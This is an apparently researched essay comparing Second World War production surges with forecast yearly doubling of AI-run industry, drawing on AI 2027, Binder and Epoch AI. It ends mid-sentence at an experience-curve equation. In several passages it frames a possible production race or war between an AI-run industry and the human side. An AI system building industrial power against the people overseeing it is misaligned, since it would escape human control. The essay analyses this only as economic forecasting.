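# Wartime production surges and the doubling time of AI-run industry: who would win a production race?

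## What is being compared when a wartime surge is set against a doubling time?

An AI-run industry would be a set of factories, mines and power plants where AI systems direct the work and robots eventually do it instead of people. None exists yet. The idea interests forecasters because an industry that builds robots, and uses them to build factories, produces its own workforce along with its machines.

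Factories have so far needed workers, so a country that doubled its factories tomorrow would have no one to run the new ones. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that this limit is why people now consume about four-fifths of what they make, while most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Under full automation, where AI and robots do every task of production, including building more robots, the owners could reinvest most of the output in new factories and equipment. Each addition would make the next one larger, so growth would compound. Using US government data on what industries buy from one another, Binder estimates that physical output could then double roughly once a year, compared with once every few decades now.

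Writers often compare the growth of AI-run industry with the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car plants to make aircraft and tanks and raised arms output many times over. The war is the obvious precedent for quickly changing what an economy makes. It is also some of the best evidence of what human-run industry can do when a government puts arms first, which would matter a good deal if an AI-run industry were ever on the other side of a conflict. Military power still depends on industrial capacity, meaning the factories, machines, power supply and workers that produce goods. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

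### The comparison in *AI 2027*

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the consequences of advanced AI, drew the parallel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He noted that American industry took several years to convert to war production with only human managers. For a new conversion, he suggested the car industry, which makes more than 60 million cars a year, whereas robot makers produce some hundreds of thousands of industrial robots. The same mass of machinery as those cars would make about a billion human-sized robots a year. At first, people would do the manual work, with an AI coaching each worker through a smartphone and headset. Shulman thought a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would need less than a year to produce another set like itself, and later a matter of months.

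The comparison reached a much larger audience in April 2025, when Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI far more capable than any human might arrive and what might follow. In the scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where an AI acts as central planner and the government waives red tape. Some of the new factories make weapons and consumer goods, but most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of that year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

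In a box headed "Robot economy doubling times", Kokotajlo and colleagues recall how wartime governments converted car factories, redirected raw materials and rerouted transport. They imagine something similar "except faster", because superintelligent AI systems manage the whole process. Existing factories switch to robots, the robots help to build better factories, and this continues until the robot economy is as large as the human one and has to find its own materials and energy.

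For the speed of this growth they offer a ladder of reference points:

- The world economy doubles every twenty years or so, and fast-growing countries such as China have sometimes managed it in under ten.
- The cars that leave a modern plant within a year weigh about as much as the plant itself, or more.
- Plants and insects can double in weeks, and bacteria in hours.

They estimate a doubling time of about a year for a zone economy that had to supply itself, and less for one that can trade with the human economy around it. They also describe growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years, which would shorten a twenty-year doubling time to seven or eight months.

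The car-factory figure comes from quick arithmetic in the footnotes to *AI 2027*. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The Empire State Building weighs 365,000 tons and has a bit over half the plant's floor area, so the plant probably weighs well under a million tons, less than its yearly output. The arithmetic is reasonable, but a car plant mostly assembles steel, glass and battery cells made in other plants, and those plants, along with the mines and power stations that supply them, would have to double too. Comparing by weight also wrongly treats a ton of cars as equivalent to a ton of machine tools.

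The wartime half of the argument has even weaker support. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that conversion goes about five times faster than in the 1940s and call this a reasonable guess. They cite a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a very large datacenter in about a tenth of the usual time, though they are quite skeptical of it. Binder used a quite different method, based on data from 402 industries, and also arrived at about a year. That agreement is a better reason to take the number seriously than anything in the box.

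### Growth multiples and doubling times

Historians and industry analysts usually report how much output rose from one year to the next. Forecasters of AI-run industry usually report a doubling time. To compare the two, take the growth multiple *g*, which is output in one year divided by output the year before. If growth is steady, a quantity that starts at 1 reaches *g* to the power *t* after *t* years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

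doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2x a year the doubling time is exactly one year. At 1.25x it is 0.693 / 0.223, or 3.1 years. (The familiar rule of dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate works only for slow growth. At 100% a year it gives 0.7 years instead of one.)

For *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of the research group Epoch AI collected yearly multiples for several products before and after a sudden jump in wartime demand, as a guide to how fast robot makers might expand. Here are some of their figures next to the rates from *AI 2027* and Binder.

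| Growth multiple per year | Doubling time | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.035x | 20 years | World economy today |
| 1.25x | 3.1 years | US fighter planes before the wartime jump |
| 1.91x | 13 months | Soviet tanks in the Second World War |
| 2x | 12 months | Projected AI-run industry |
| 2.8x | 8 months | US fighter planes in the Second World War |
| 4.65x | 5 months | US synthetic rubber in the Second World War |
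| about 8,000x | 4 weeks | An industry that copied itself as fast as some insects |

Denain and Rivière report that, in the most comparable cases, demand shocks accelerated production growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times. These figures are the growth multiple after the shock divided by the growth multiple before it, not multiples of output. For US fighter planes, the ratio is 2.8 divided by 1.25, or 2.2, but the doubling time fell from 37 months to 8, a much bigger change than "2.2 times" suggests.

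Loose wording can also confuse the comparison. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 summary of a later scenario by the same team, describes "economic growth roughly doubling every year" even after the United States and China agree to slow down. This presumably means that the economy doubles in size each year, though read literally it means that the growth rate doubles, for example from 3% to 6% to 12%.

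### Why the faster rate need not win

On this common scale, the fastest wartime surges beat the projection. American fighter production grew 2.8x a year and synthetic rubber production 4.65x, while the projection that worries people has AI-run industry growing 2x a year. If only these rates mattered, the human side would win from any starting position, given enough time.

A wartime surge ends, so the outcome of a production race depends on how long each side's growth lasts and how much industry each side has at the start, at least as much as on the growth rates themselves. If two sides begin with equal arms output, and one grows at 2.8x a year for three years and then levels off, it ends up at about 22 times its original output. If the other keeps doubling every year, it reaches only 8 times its original output after three years, but it draws level after about four and a half years and reaches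 1,024 times by year ten. If the doubling side had instead begun with a hundredth of the other's output, it would need about six and a half more years to catch up, and a war could easily be over by then.

The example also compares two rates that measure different things, and those differences partly explain why a surge ends.

### Output and capacity

A factory's output is what it makes in a year, and its capacity is what its buildings, machines and workers could make. Output can rise a long way without an increase in capacity. A factory that runs one shift a day can roughly triple its output by adding two more, with no new machines, if it can find the workers and parts. It can only do this once, and after that it needs more buildings and machines to raise output further.

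Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory takes six to nine months in China at the fastest, more typically ten to twelve, and two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. Until the new lines open, they argue, robot output cannot grow much faster than its current trend. A line that stands idle while engineers install machinery and then starts up at full speed can have the same yearly multiple as one that grew a little every week, so the multiple doesn't show how uneven the growth was.

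The projected doubling of an AI-run industry is a doubling of capacity. Its factories, power stations and robot workers all double, and output rises as a result. An industry that stopped making weapons for two years to build factories would look weak if judged by the number of weapons it had, but it would be about four times as large at the end.

### One product and the whole economy

A single product can grow at almost any rate if it starts small enough. US synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, which explains much of its 4.65x growth. Robots show the same pattern today. Denain and Rivière estimate that production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, or growing 4x a year, but from a base that reached only about 16,000 machines in 2025. Production of robotic arms, an established product at about 570,000 a year, doubles every eight years. They call the humanoid trend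 probably anomalous and trust it less than the slower figures.

Unlike output of a single weapon, a whole economy can keep growing only if steel, electricity, machine tools and transport all grow together. Binder's yearly doubling refers to this broader growth, so it is a much stronger claim than a yearly doubling of tank output would be. Comparing 2.8x for fighters with 2x for an entire industrial system therefore makes the fighter surge look more impressive than it was.

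Even "the whole economy" can mean different things. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it to gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of everything an economy produces, because he expects mass automation to upend the prices any conversion relies on. Economists who doubt explosive growth mostly argue about GDP. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. GDP would double in about seven years at 10% growth and in fourteen to eighteen years at 4 to 5%, while Binder's doubling time for physical output is one year. Some of this gap comes from disagreement about how soon AI could change production. But physical output could in principle rise much faster than GDP if the goods became cheap enough, so the two forecasts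 conflict less directly than they appear to.

### Moving resources and adding to them

Arms output is an economy's total output multiplied by the share that goes to arms. A wartime surge mainly raises that share. In a hypothetical case where a government raises it from 2% to 40% in three years, arms output grows twentyfold even if the economy as a whole doesn't grow. That is 2.7x a year, or a doubling time of about eight months. This kind of growth is limited because the share cannot pass 100%, and in practice it stops well short of that because people have to eat and the arms factories need supplies.

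Compounding growth works on the total. It has limits too, in materials, energy and land, but they lie much further away.

Economists disagree about whether the American surge also left a larger or more productive economy behind it. Many long thought it did, but Alexander Field argues that wartime mass production had little relevance for the postwar period, because the mix of goods and the underlying costs were peculiar to the war. By his account, total factor productivity in manufacturing, the output from a given amount of labour and capital combined, fell between 1941 and 1948. If he is right, American manufacturers learned little from mass-producing bombers that helped them make other goods.

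The AI side, too, would grow partly by moving existing resources as well as by adding new ones. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy begins by converting existing factories. In one branch, the leading AI company buys about a tenth of America's car factories, enough to make perhaps 100,000 robots a month, and human workers install the equipment under AI direction. Trade with the human economy also brings the doubling time below a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect this help to be very large early on, while there is plenty to buy and cannibalize, and to fade as the robot economy outgrows its suppliers. Much of the early speed therefore comes from redirecting existing resources, as in a wartime surge, and it depends on factories, parts and workers that the human side would want if the two were at war.

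## How fast did arms production grow in the Second World War?

In 1939 American aircraft makers built planes largely by hand and considered an order for fifty large. In 1944 they finished a military plane every five and a half minutes. The yearly figures below come from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. They cover the number of military planes and the total weight of their airframes, which exclude engines, propellers and some other equipment. The multiples for 1945 compare the production rate in the first eight months of that year with the rate in 1944.

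| Year | Military aircraft | Growth multiple | Doubling time | Airframe weight, million pounds | Growth multiple | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1939 | 2,141 | | | | | |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 2.8x | 8 months | 24.6 | | |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2x | 7 months | 90.5 | 3.7x | 6 months |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5x | 9 months | 314.8 | 3.5x | 7 months |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8x | 14 months | 758.8 | 2.4x | 9 months |
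| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1x | 6 years | 1,101.1 | 1.5x | 22 months |
| 1945, to August | 46,001 | 0.7x | | 580.3 | 0.8x | |

Total weight is a better measure of aircraft output than the number of planes. Trainers made up nearly half the planes built in 1941 but only 8% of those built in 1944, when much of the effort went into heavy bombers. The average plane weighed less than 3,500 pounds at the start of 1941 and almost 11,000 at the end of 1944. So the total weight of planes built rose by 45% in 1944, while their number rose by only 12%.

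Over the whole period from 1939 to 1944, airframe weight grew about 64-fold. That is six doublings in five years, or one every ten months. The value of the industry's output grew about 70-fold, from $225 million to some $16 billion by the figures in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The American Aerospace Industry During World War II*, which gives almost the same doubling time. (A 64-fold rise implies about 17 million pounds in 1939. That figure probably includes civil planes, since otherwise weight grew by less than half in 1940 while the number of military planes nearly tripled.)

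Forecasters project that AI-run industry would double once a year. At that rate, an industry would have grown 32-fold from 1939 to 1944, half as much as American aircraft production did. By 1945 it would have reached 64 times its starting size and overtaken American aircraft production, which fell that year to about 50 times its 1939 level as the armed forces cut their orders.

The ten-month average also doesn't show that growth slowed. By either measure, the growth multiple fell every year after 1941, and monthly output peaked at 9,113 planes in March 1944.

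### How much depends on the starting figure

Published figures for American aircraft production in 1939 vary widely. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives 921 warplanes. The official historians count 2,141 military aircraft. Harr's 1965 article *Industry and World War II*, written when he headed the industry's trade association, puts the number at 2,250. The Centennial of Flight Commission counts just under 6,000 aircraft of all kinds, including small private planes.

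Growth from the lowest of these figures, 921, to the 96,318 planes of 1944 was 105-fold, or a doubling every nine months. The official count gives 45-fold growth and a doubling every eleven months, and the count of all aircraft gives 16-fold and fifteen months. The figure of 921 looks too low, because the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) records 143 military planes for January 1939 alone, a pace that would have produced about 1,700 over the year. The smaller count probably leaves out planes built for Britain and France, which were then the industry's main customers.

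The uncertainty matters less in later years. From 1941 onwards the starting numbers are large and the sources agree on them. The multiples for 1942 and 1943 (3.5x and 2.4x by weight) are therefore the safest guide to how fast a large industry could expand production in wartime, and both exceed one doubling a year.

### More workers, and more from each of them

Between 1940 and 1944, by the official historians' rough estimate, the aircraft industry's floor space grew about twelvefold, its workforce about sixteenfold, and its airframe output by weight 45-fold. Output per worker therefore grew a little under threefold. By these figures, hiring contributed more to the growth in output than higher productivity did, although the historians conclude that new production techniques did more than any other factor to make the production record possible. The techniques may still deserve much of the credit,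 because assembly lines let manufacturers hire people who had never worked on a plane.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944) reports a larger productivity gain over a shorter period. Monthly output per employee rose 4.6-fold, from 21 pounds of airframe in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944. Starting from January 1941 probably exaggerates the gain, because the plants were then full of recruits who had yet to finish many planes. The bureau also found that manufacturers kept to their schedules in 1944 even as employment fell by 14% from its peak of 2.1 million.

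### The delay before the steep rise: Willow Run

President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940. A hundred days later, the armed forces had ordered 343. Harr recalled that only four of the nineteen major American wartime models were in production in mid-1940, and that banks would not lend for new factories until manufacturers had firm contracts. The industry was making planes at a rate of 29,000 a year by December 1941 and 65,000 a year by December 1942, so it took about two years to reach Roosevelt's rate. British and French orders had been paying for new factory space since 1938, which gave the industry a head start.

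In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited the San Diego factory that made the B-24 heavy bomber and sketched a plant to build it the way Ford built cars. Work on the site, at Willow Run near Detroit, began that spring. The first complete bomber came off the line in September 1942, twenty months after the sketch.

Output then stayed low for another year. Ford delivered 6,791 planes during the war, and the Centennial of Flight Commission dates 5,476 of Willow Run's bombers to 1944 and 1945, which leaves only about 1,300 for 1942 and 1943. At one point the government considered taking over the plant. In 1944 Willow Run finally reached the output Sorensen had planned. It built more than 400 bombers in its best months and 92 million pounds of airframe over the year, over half as much as all of Germany produced. By then the air force was more interested in the larger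 B-29.

Much of the delay came from preparing to make the aircraft, not from putting up the building. Ford's engineers found that drawings existed for only about 80% of the B-24, and that many of these contradicted one another, because skilled mechanics had been filling the gaps from memory. They replaced 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000. They also had to design new tools and learn to work in thin aluminium sheet, and they needed more help from the established aircraft makers than Ford had expected.

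The established makers were usually quicker. *The Production Record* has dates for twelve major combat planes, and most took about a year to go from the first production plane to the 500th. The P-40 fighter took six months and the P-38 nineteen. The 500th P-51 fighter was built two years after design began, and the 500th B-29 four years after. Design work on almost everything that American factories made in large numbers during the war began before the country entered it.

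This delay puts the human side at a disadvantage in a short race, because a surge that reaches 3x a year only after eighteen months of preparation helps much less than the multiple suggests. It would also slow an AI that had to convert human factories. Advanced AI might redraw the plans for a bomber in days, but the plant would still have to wait for its machine tools.

### Liberty ships

Shipbuilding shows the same pattern, but the time per unit fell more sharply. Liberty ships were plain cargo vessels that could carry about 10,000 tons, and eighteen American yards built 2,710 of them between 1941 and 1945. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from keel laying to delivery at the end of 1941. By 1943 the average was about 42 days. In November 1942 a yard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel, but it did so for publicity,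 and workers had assembled large sections in advance.

Deliveries of all merchant ships from American yards rose from about 1 million tons of carrying capacity in 1941 to 8 million in 1942 and 19 million in 1943, then fell to about 16 million in 1944. Deliveries therefore multiplied by around 7 or 8 in 1942 and by 2.4 in 1943.

A yard that finishes a ship in a sixth of the time can deliver about six times as many from the same berths, if it gets enough steel and labour. So a good part of the shipping surge needed no new shipyards. The yards could cut build times this much because the first ships took so long, with crews who had never built one and methods that nobody had tried at that scale. They could not have made another sixfold cut, which would have meant an average of one week per ship.

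### The other powers grew more slowly

None of the other major powers doubled its aircraft output in any year from 1940 to 1944. Britain came closest, when its output grew 1.9-fold in 1940. Over the five years to 1944, the number of planes built per year grew 3.3-fold in Britain (doubling roughly every three years), 4.8-fold in Germany (a little over two years) and 6.3-fold in Japan (a little under two years).

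The German figure overstates how much production grew. Germany switched to small fighters as Allied bombing grew heavier, and the average weight of its airframes fell from about 7,000 pounds in 1941 to just over 4,000 in 1944. The number of German planes rose by 56% in 1944, but their total weight rose by only 23%.

Aircraft were only one part of the war effort, and valuing output in common prices helps in comparing the rest. In 1946 Raymond Goldsmith, who had run the economics and planning division of the US War Production Board, estimated each country's output of combat munitions in 1944 American prices. The economic historian Mark Harrison reproduced his figures in *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison 1988). They are in billions of dollars, and the multiples and the total, which includes Canada, are calculated from them.

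| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Fastest yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 | 4.4x (1942) |
| Britain | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 1.9x (1941) |
| Soviet Union | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 | 1.7x (1941) |
| Germany | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 | 1.6x (1943) |
| Japan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 2.0x (1941) |
| All, with Canada | 17 | 28 | 53 | 82.5 | 93.5 | 1.9x (1942) |

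The bottom row, which shows the combined munitions output of the major powers, may be the most useful for judging a race between AI-run industry and the rest of the world. Combined output did not quite double even in its best year, and it doubled about every twenty months over the four years. The American rate was possible because the United States had by far the largest economy and had hardly begun to rearm, while Germany had been rearming heavily for years. These countries were also bombing and invading one another, so a united human side might expand production faster than they did as a group.

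The Soviet row is the least certain. It shows munitions output growing 3.2-fold from 1940 to 1944, but the official Soviet index, which Harrison re-examined in *The volume of Soviet munitions output, 1937-1944*, shows 2.5-fold growth.

*Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (Harrison, 2000) reports that the Soviet Union made 2,800 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1940, 6,600 in 1941, 24,700 in 1942, 24,000 in 1943 and 29,000 in 1944. The 3.7x jump in 1942 came while German armies held a large part of the country. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) estimates that Soviet gross domestic product fell by about a quarter that year, which is strong evidence that the surge came from moving resources into tank production.

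According to Harrison's 1998 figures, the American economy grew faster during the war than in almost any other period, but its total output did not quite double between 1938 and 1944. Its doubling time was six and a half years, compared with ten months for airframes.

In the 1998 tables, the American weapon counts for 1941 cover only December, and the Soviet counts cover only the second half of the year, so growth rates for 1942 calculated from them are too high. American tank output rose about sixfold in 1942, from 4,052 to 24,997, according to the full-year counts in *U.S. arms production*, a compilation on a military history website. Using the December count for 1941 would make the increase look thirtyfold.

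### The shape of the climb

For the 2000 study Harrison also fitted logistic curves to the war production of several countries. A logistic curve is S-shaped, with nearly exponential growth at first and then a gradual approach to a ceiling. Its equation is

*y* = *k* / (1 + e^(*a* + *bt*))

where *y* is output as a share of its wartime peak, *t* is time in years, *k* is the ceiling and *a* shifts the curve in time. The number *b*, which is negative, sets how steep the climb is. Far below the ceiling, output grows at a continuous rate equal to *b* without its minus sign, so the early doubling time is ln 2 divided by that rate.

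Harrison's estimates of *b* are −1.80 for the United States, −1.32 for the Soviet Union and −1.01 for Britain, which imply early doubling times of about five, six and eight months. All three are faster than one doubling a year, but they hold only while output is a small fraction of its eventual peak. A logistic curve's growth rate falls to half its early value at half the ceiling, and to a tenth at nine-tenths of the ceiling. Harrison fitted the curves only to the period before each country's peak, so they leave out the decline that followed.

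Germany didn't fit the pattern. The best-fitting curve for its output treats the July 1944 peak as the start of an enormous further rise, which Harrison rightly calls implausible. German production rose gradually, while Soviet production was within 5% of its peak by the end of 1942, eighteen months before German production approached its own. Harrison attributes the gap mainly to mass production. At the start of 1944 German factories were making 42 types of aircraft and Soviet factories 18, because German officers kept asking for variety and refinements while Soviet officers accepted long runs of a few robust designs. Germany appeared to have the stronger industry, so anyone forecasting from 1940 industrial capacity alone would have wrongly predicted that Germany would win.

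### Growth before and after a demand shock

This is Denain and Rivière's full table of products for which demand jumped in wartime, with the ratios and doubling times calculated.

| Case | Multiple before | Multiple after | After divided by before | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US fighter planes | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 | 37 months | 8 months |
| US tanks | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 | 9 months | 6 months |
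| Soviet tanks | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 | 30 months | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1x | 4.65x | 4.7 | none | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 | 80 months | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1x | 1.7x | 1.7 | none | 16 months |

The range of 1.4 to 2.2 given for the most comparable cases matches the ratios for the three Second World War vehicles at the top of the table. Shells also fall within this range, but rubber is far above it and the drones are below it.

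Three cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and the averages hide large differences between years. The American tank figure matches average growth from 1940 to 1943, when yearly output went from 331 to 29,497. Output rose 12x in 1941, 6x in 1942 and 1.2x in 1943, then fell by 40% in 1944. The Soviet figure matches the average from 1941 to 1943, which combines a 3.7x rise in 1942 with a slight decline in 1943. The Soviet average from 1940 to 1942 is 3.0x. Neither country's tank output grew at close to the table's rate in any single year.

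Fighter planes are a better case because their growth lasted longer. By the official count, though, American fighter production grew 2.4x in 1942, 2.2x in 1943 and 1.6x in 1944. These rates are all below the 2.8x in the table, which must therefore partly reflect low output in 1940 or earlier. Denain and Rivière infer that a shock can sustain faster growth for years. The fighter figures partly support this, but most of the increase in tank production came within two years.

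It is also unclear whether the factor applies to products whose output was already growing fast. Denain and Rivière apply it to four-legged robots, whose production now doubles every ten months, and get a doubling time of five to eight months. American tanks are the only wartime product in the table whose production was growing that quickly beforehand, and the United States was then building so few that a single new order could have determined the growth rate.

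They check the method by estimating humanoid robot production in two ways. With a shock at the end of 2027, the historical factor gives a production rate of 10 to 30 million robots a year by the end of 2030. Working instead from the time needed to build factories and the supply of precision gears, they find 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would need unusual luck. The second estimate allows for the delay that held up Willow Run and is probably the better one. Both estimates assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, so they show what the human side of a race could do, and apply to an AI's side only while it still relies on human factories and staff.

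## Why did wartime growth level off?

If a government raised arms production from 2% to 40% of national output in three years, arms output would double about every eight months even if the economy did not grow. At that pace, arms would take up 80% of national output eight months later and more than 100% three months after that, which is impossible.

Counting in doublings shows how much room a surge has. Since arms output is total output multiplied by the arms share,

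doublings of arms output = doublings of total output + doublings of the arms share

and only the arms share has a fixed limit. A country that starts at 2% can double its share 5.6 times before it reaches 100%. At 40% it has 1.3 doublings left, and in practice it could not use all of that. From then on, arms output can grow little faster than the economy as a whole.

### How much came from a larger share

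Goldsmith estimates that American munitions output rose 28-fold from 1940 to 1944, or 4.8 doublings. By Harrison's figures, the whole economy did not quite double even over the longer period from 1938 to 1944. So less than one of those munitions doublings came from growth in total output, and about four came from munitions' rising share of it.

Military spending had been a tiny share of American output. The army and navy together spent less than $1 billion in every fiscal year from 1922 to 1935, according to *Fiscal Planning for Total War*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study. By the end of 1942 the war programme took 40% of total output, according to a Time magazine report on a statement by Donald Nelson, chairman of the War Production Board, the civilian agency that supervised American war industry. Nelson warned that the country had no more slack in manpower or materials.

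The Federal Reserve's indexes of physical output for individual industries show the same thing. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* gives these figures, with 1939 set at 100.

| Industry | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shipbuilding | 159 | 375 | 1,091 | 1,815 | 1,710 |
| Aluminium | 126 | 189 | 318 | 561 | 474 |
| Industrial chemicals | 127 | 175 | 238 | 306 | 337 |
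| Steel | 131 | 171 | 190 | 202 | 197 |
| Food products | 105 | 118 | 124 | 134 | 141 |
| Furniture | 110 | 136 | 133 | 139 | 135 |
| Clothing | 97 | 112 | 104 | 100 | 95 |

Steel output doubled in four years and then stopped growing, and most of the increase came before the United States entered the war. From 1941 to 1943 shipbuilding grew nearly fivefold while steel grew by 18%, so much of the steel used in ships must have previously gone to other users. Car makers were an obvious source, since in 1939 they used 18% of the country's steel, along with 80% of its rubber (Field 2018, *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*).

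The Federal Reserve's overall production index is less reliable for these years. Field (2025) points out in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that by 1944 its compilers were estimating more than half of the index from hours worked, adding an assumed and mostly optimistic allowance for rising productivity. Steel and aluminium can be weighed, so their figures are probably more reliable than those for ships.

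Part of the growth in total output was also a one-time gain from putting unemployed people to work. Unemployment fell from 10.9% in May 1940 to 1.5% in August 1945, according to *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (Rockoff, 2025). A fall that size raises employment by about a tenth. Rockoff also finds that consumer spending, after inflation, stayed above its 1940 level in every year of the war, although rationing and price controls make it hard to measure. If he is right, the United States could have restricted civilian consumption more than it did, and its production ceiling was partly a political choice.

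### How fast capacity grew

The war programme displaced much private investment. Real private investment fell by 64% from 1941 to 1943, according to calculations by the economic historian Robert Higgs quoted in The Daily Signal. The government offset some of this fall by paying for war plants. Field estimates that government-owned factories and equipment added 8% to the private manufacturing capital stock in 1941 and 50% in 1944.

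If the private stock stayed level over those three years, total manufacturing capital grew by 39%, a doubling time of a little over six years. Over the longer period from 1941 to 1948, Field finds growth of 6.75% a year, or a doubling in ten years. These are the right wartime figures to compare with the yearly doubling that forecasters project for AI-run industry, because both measure capacity. By this measure, the projected growth is several times faster than any the United States achieved during the war.

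### The feasibility dispute

During 1942 American officials argued over how close war production was to its ceiling. The economist Robert Nathan led the War Production Board's small Planning Committee, and Simon Kuznets, who had done much to develop national income statistics, headed its research. They estimated what the whole economy could produce with its available workers, and then how much of that could go to war. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) describes how this analysis challenged the supply demands of the president and the armed services.

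The committee's first estimates appear in the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946). At the first meeting, in February 1942, Nathan presented an analysis that put national income at $105 to $110 billion for that year and about $125 billion for 1943. According to the analysis, the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942 and $60 billion in 1943. Even without soldiers' pay and food, this would take more than a third of national income in 1942 and almost half in 1943.

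In December 1941, the plans for 1942 totaled $35 billion, which was within reach. By February, larger orders for ships, factories and supplies to allies had raised the total to $47 billion. Nelson decided that industry should try for the higher figure anyway.

By October the target for 1943 was $97 billion, including work left over from 1942. Kuznets proposed $75 billion. Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the army's supply organisation, was furious at the committee's report, according to HistoryNet. He conceded that the 1942 goals would probably slip by three months, but objected that lower goals would force the army to recalculate its entire supply programme. Thomas Blaisdell, another member of the committee, thought the expected delay already proved the goals were too high. Nathan complained that Somervell's written reply missed the importance of a feasible programme and of a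 senior body that would consider strategy and production together.

The board objected to impossible targets because factories would use scarce metal on things they couldn't finish, and builders would put up plants that would never get enough materials. Nathan and his colleague Fred Searls considered unnecessary construction the biggest waste in the programme. It also took workers away from places where war industries were already short of them. *Industrial Mobilization* quotes the historian Alan Milward, who likewise found that the government had helped to build factories with no prospect of getting the raw materials they needed.

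Kuznets showed that if aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies kept their $49 billion, everything else would have to fall from $48 billion to $26 billion. The committee recommended a smaller ground army, partly because the country lacked the ships to carry and supply so many troops overseas. It also recommended less construction.

On 13 October the War Production Board resolved that the programme was beyond the country's capacity. Six days later Nelson told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that industry could deliver about $75 billion in 1943, against military requirements of $92 billion. He asked them to choose which deliveries could wait until 1944. Kuznets had pointed out that postponing orders would work as well as cancelling them and would meet less resistance. In the eventual compromise, the military conceded that its goals "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production".

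Production in 1943 supported the economists. American factories made $56.4 billion of munitions that year, according to the War Production Board series in *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996). This figure excludes construction, so it isn't exactly comparable with Kuznets's total, but it was far below the original programme. For aircraft, even the doubters were too optimistic. They questioned whether industry could make more than 112,000 planes in 1943, when the official goal was 125,000. It made about 86,000, although heavier bombers account for some of the gap.

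### Shortages and the Controlled Materials Plan

Estimates of shortages in individual materials were consistent with Kuznets's totals. In September 1942, planners expected steel supplies to fall 11% short of requirements in the last quarter of the year, but only 3% short on average over 18 months. Stacy May, the board's director of statistics, reported in October that copper was 26% short and aluminium 14%.

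Finished parts could be even scarcer than raw metal. Aircraft makers needed aluminium forgings, engines and propellers, and the plants that made these needed machine tools. Extra aluminium was little use to a factory waiting for propellers, so one shortage could hold back production even when most supplies were adequate. Nathan's committee saw that this problem did not show up in yearly totals, because metal delivered in December cannot go into a plane due in March.

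Until then the government had handled shortages with priority ratings. A factory had to fill orders rated A-1 before those rated A-2. But officials had a strong incentive to give their own orders the top rating, and contractors passed it on to their suppliers. Once too many orders carried an A-1, officials split it into ten grades and later added ratings above it. A second scheme, which made each manufacturer apply for materials, also disappointed.

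The Controlled Materials Plan replaced these with a form of rationing for steel, copper and aluminium. It worked in five steps:

1. Seven agencies, among them the army, the navy and the office in charge of civilian supply, told the War Production Board how much of each metal they needed.
2. The board compared these requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency trimmed its programme to fit and divided its metal among its main contractors.
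4. Each contractor gave its suppliers a share, with a number that worked like a ration ticket.
5. The mills filled orders that carried a valid number and reported what they had shipped.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue convincingly that this plan came too late to explain the production success of 1943, though many historians have credited it. The plan took effect on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when total munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Agencies and contractors then left part of their allotments unused, which suggests that metal was no longer very scarce. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the earlier delays mostly reflected the time needed to build and equip factories, and that firms did much of the coordinating through their ordinary dealings with each other.

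The reason growth leveled off matters for forecasts that rely on AI to direct factories better than people did. Better scheduling might have prevented a good deal of waste in 1942, but by mid-1943 there was much less waste left to prevent. No allocation system could raise the share of output going to arms above 100%.

### How much experience added

A country can escape the limit on reallocation to some extent by getting more from the same workers and materials. One way to do this is through practice. An experience curve describes a unit cost that falls by a fixed fraction each time cumulative output, the total number made so far, doubles. Its equation is

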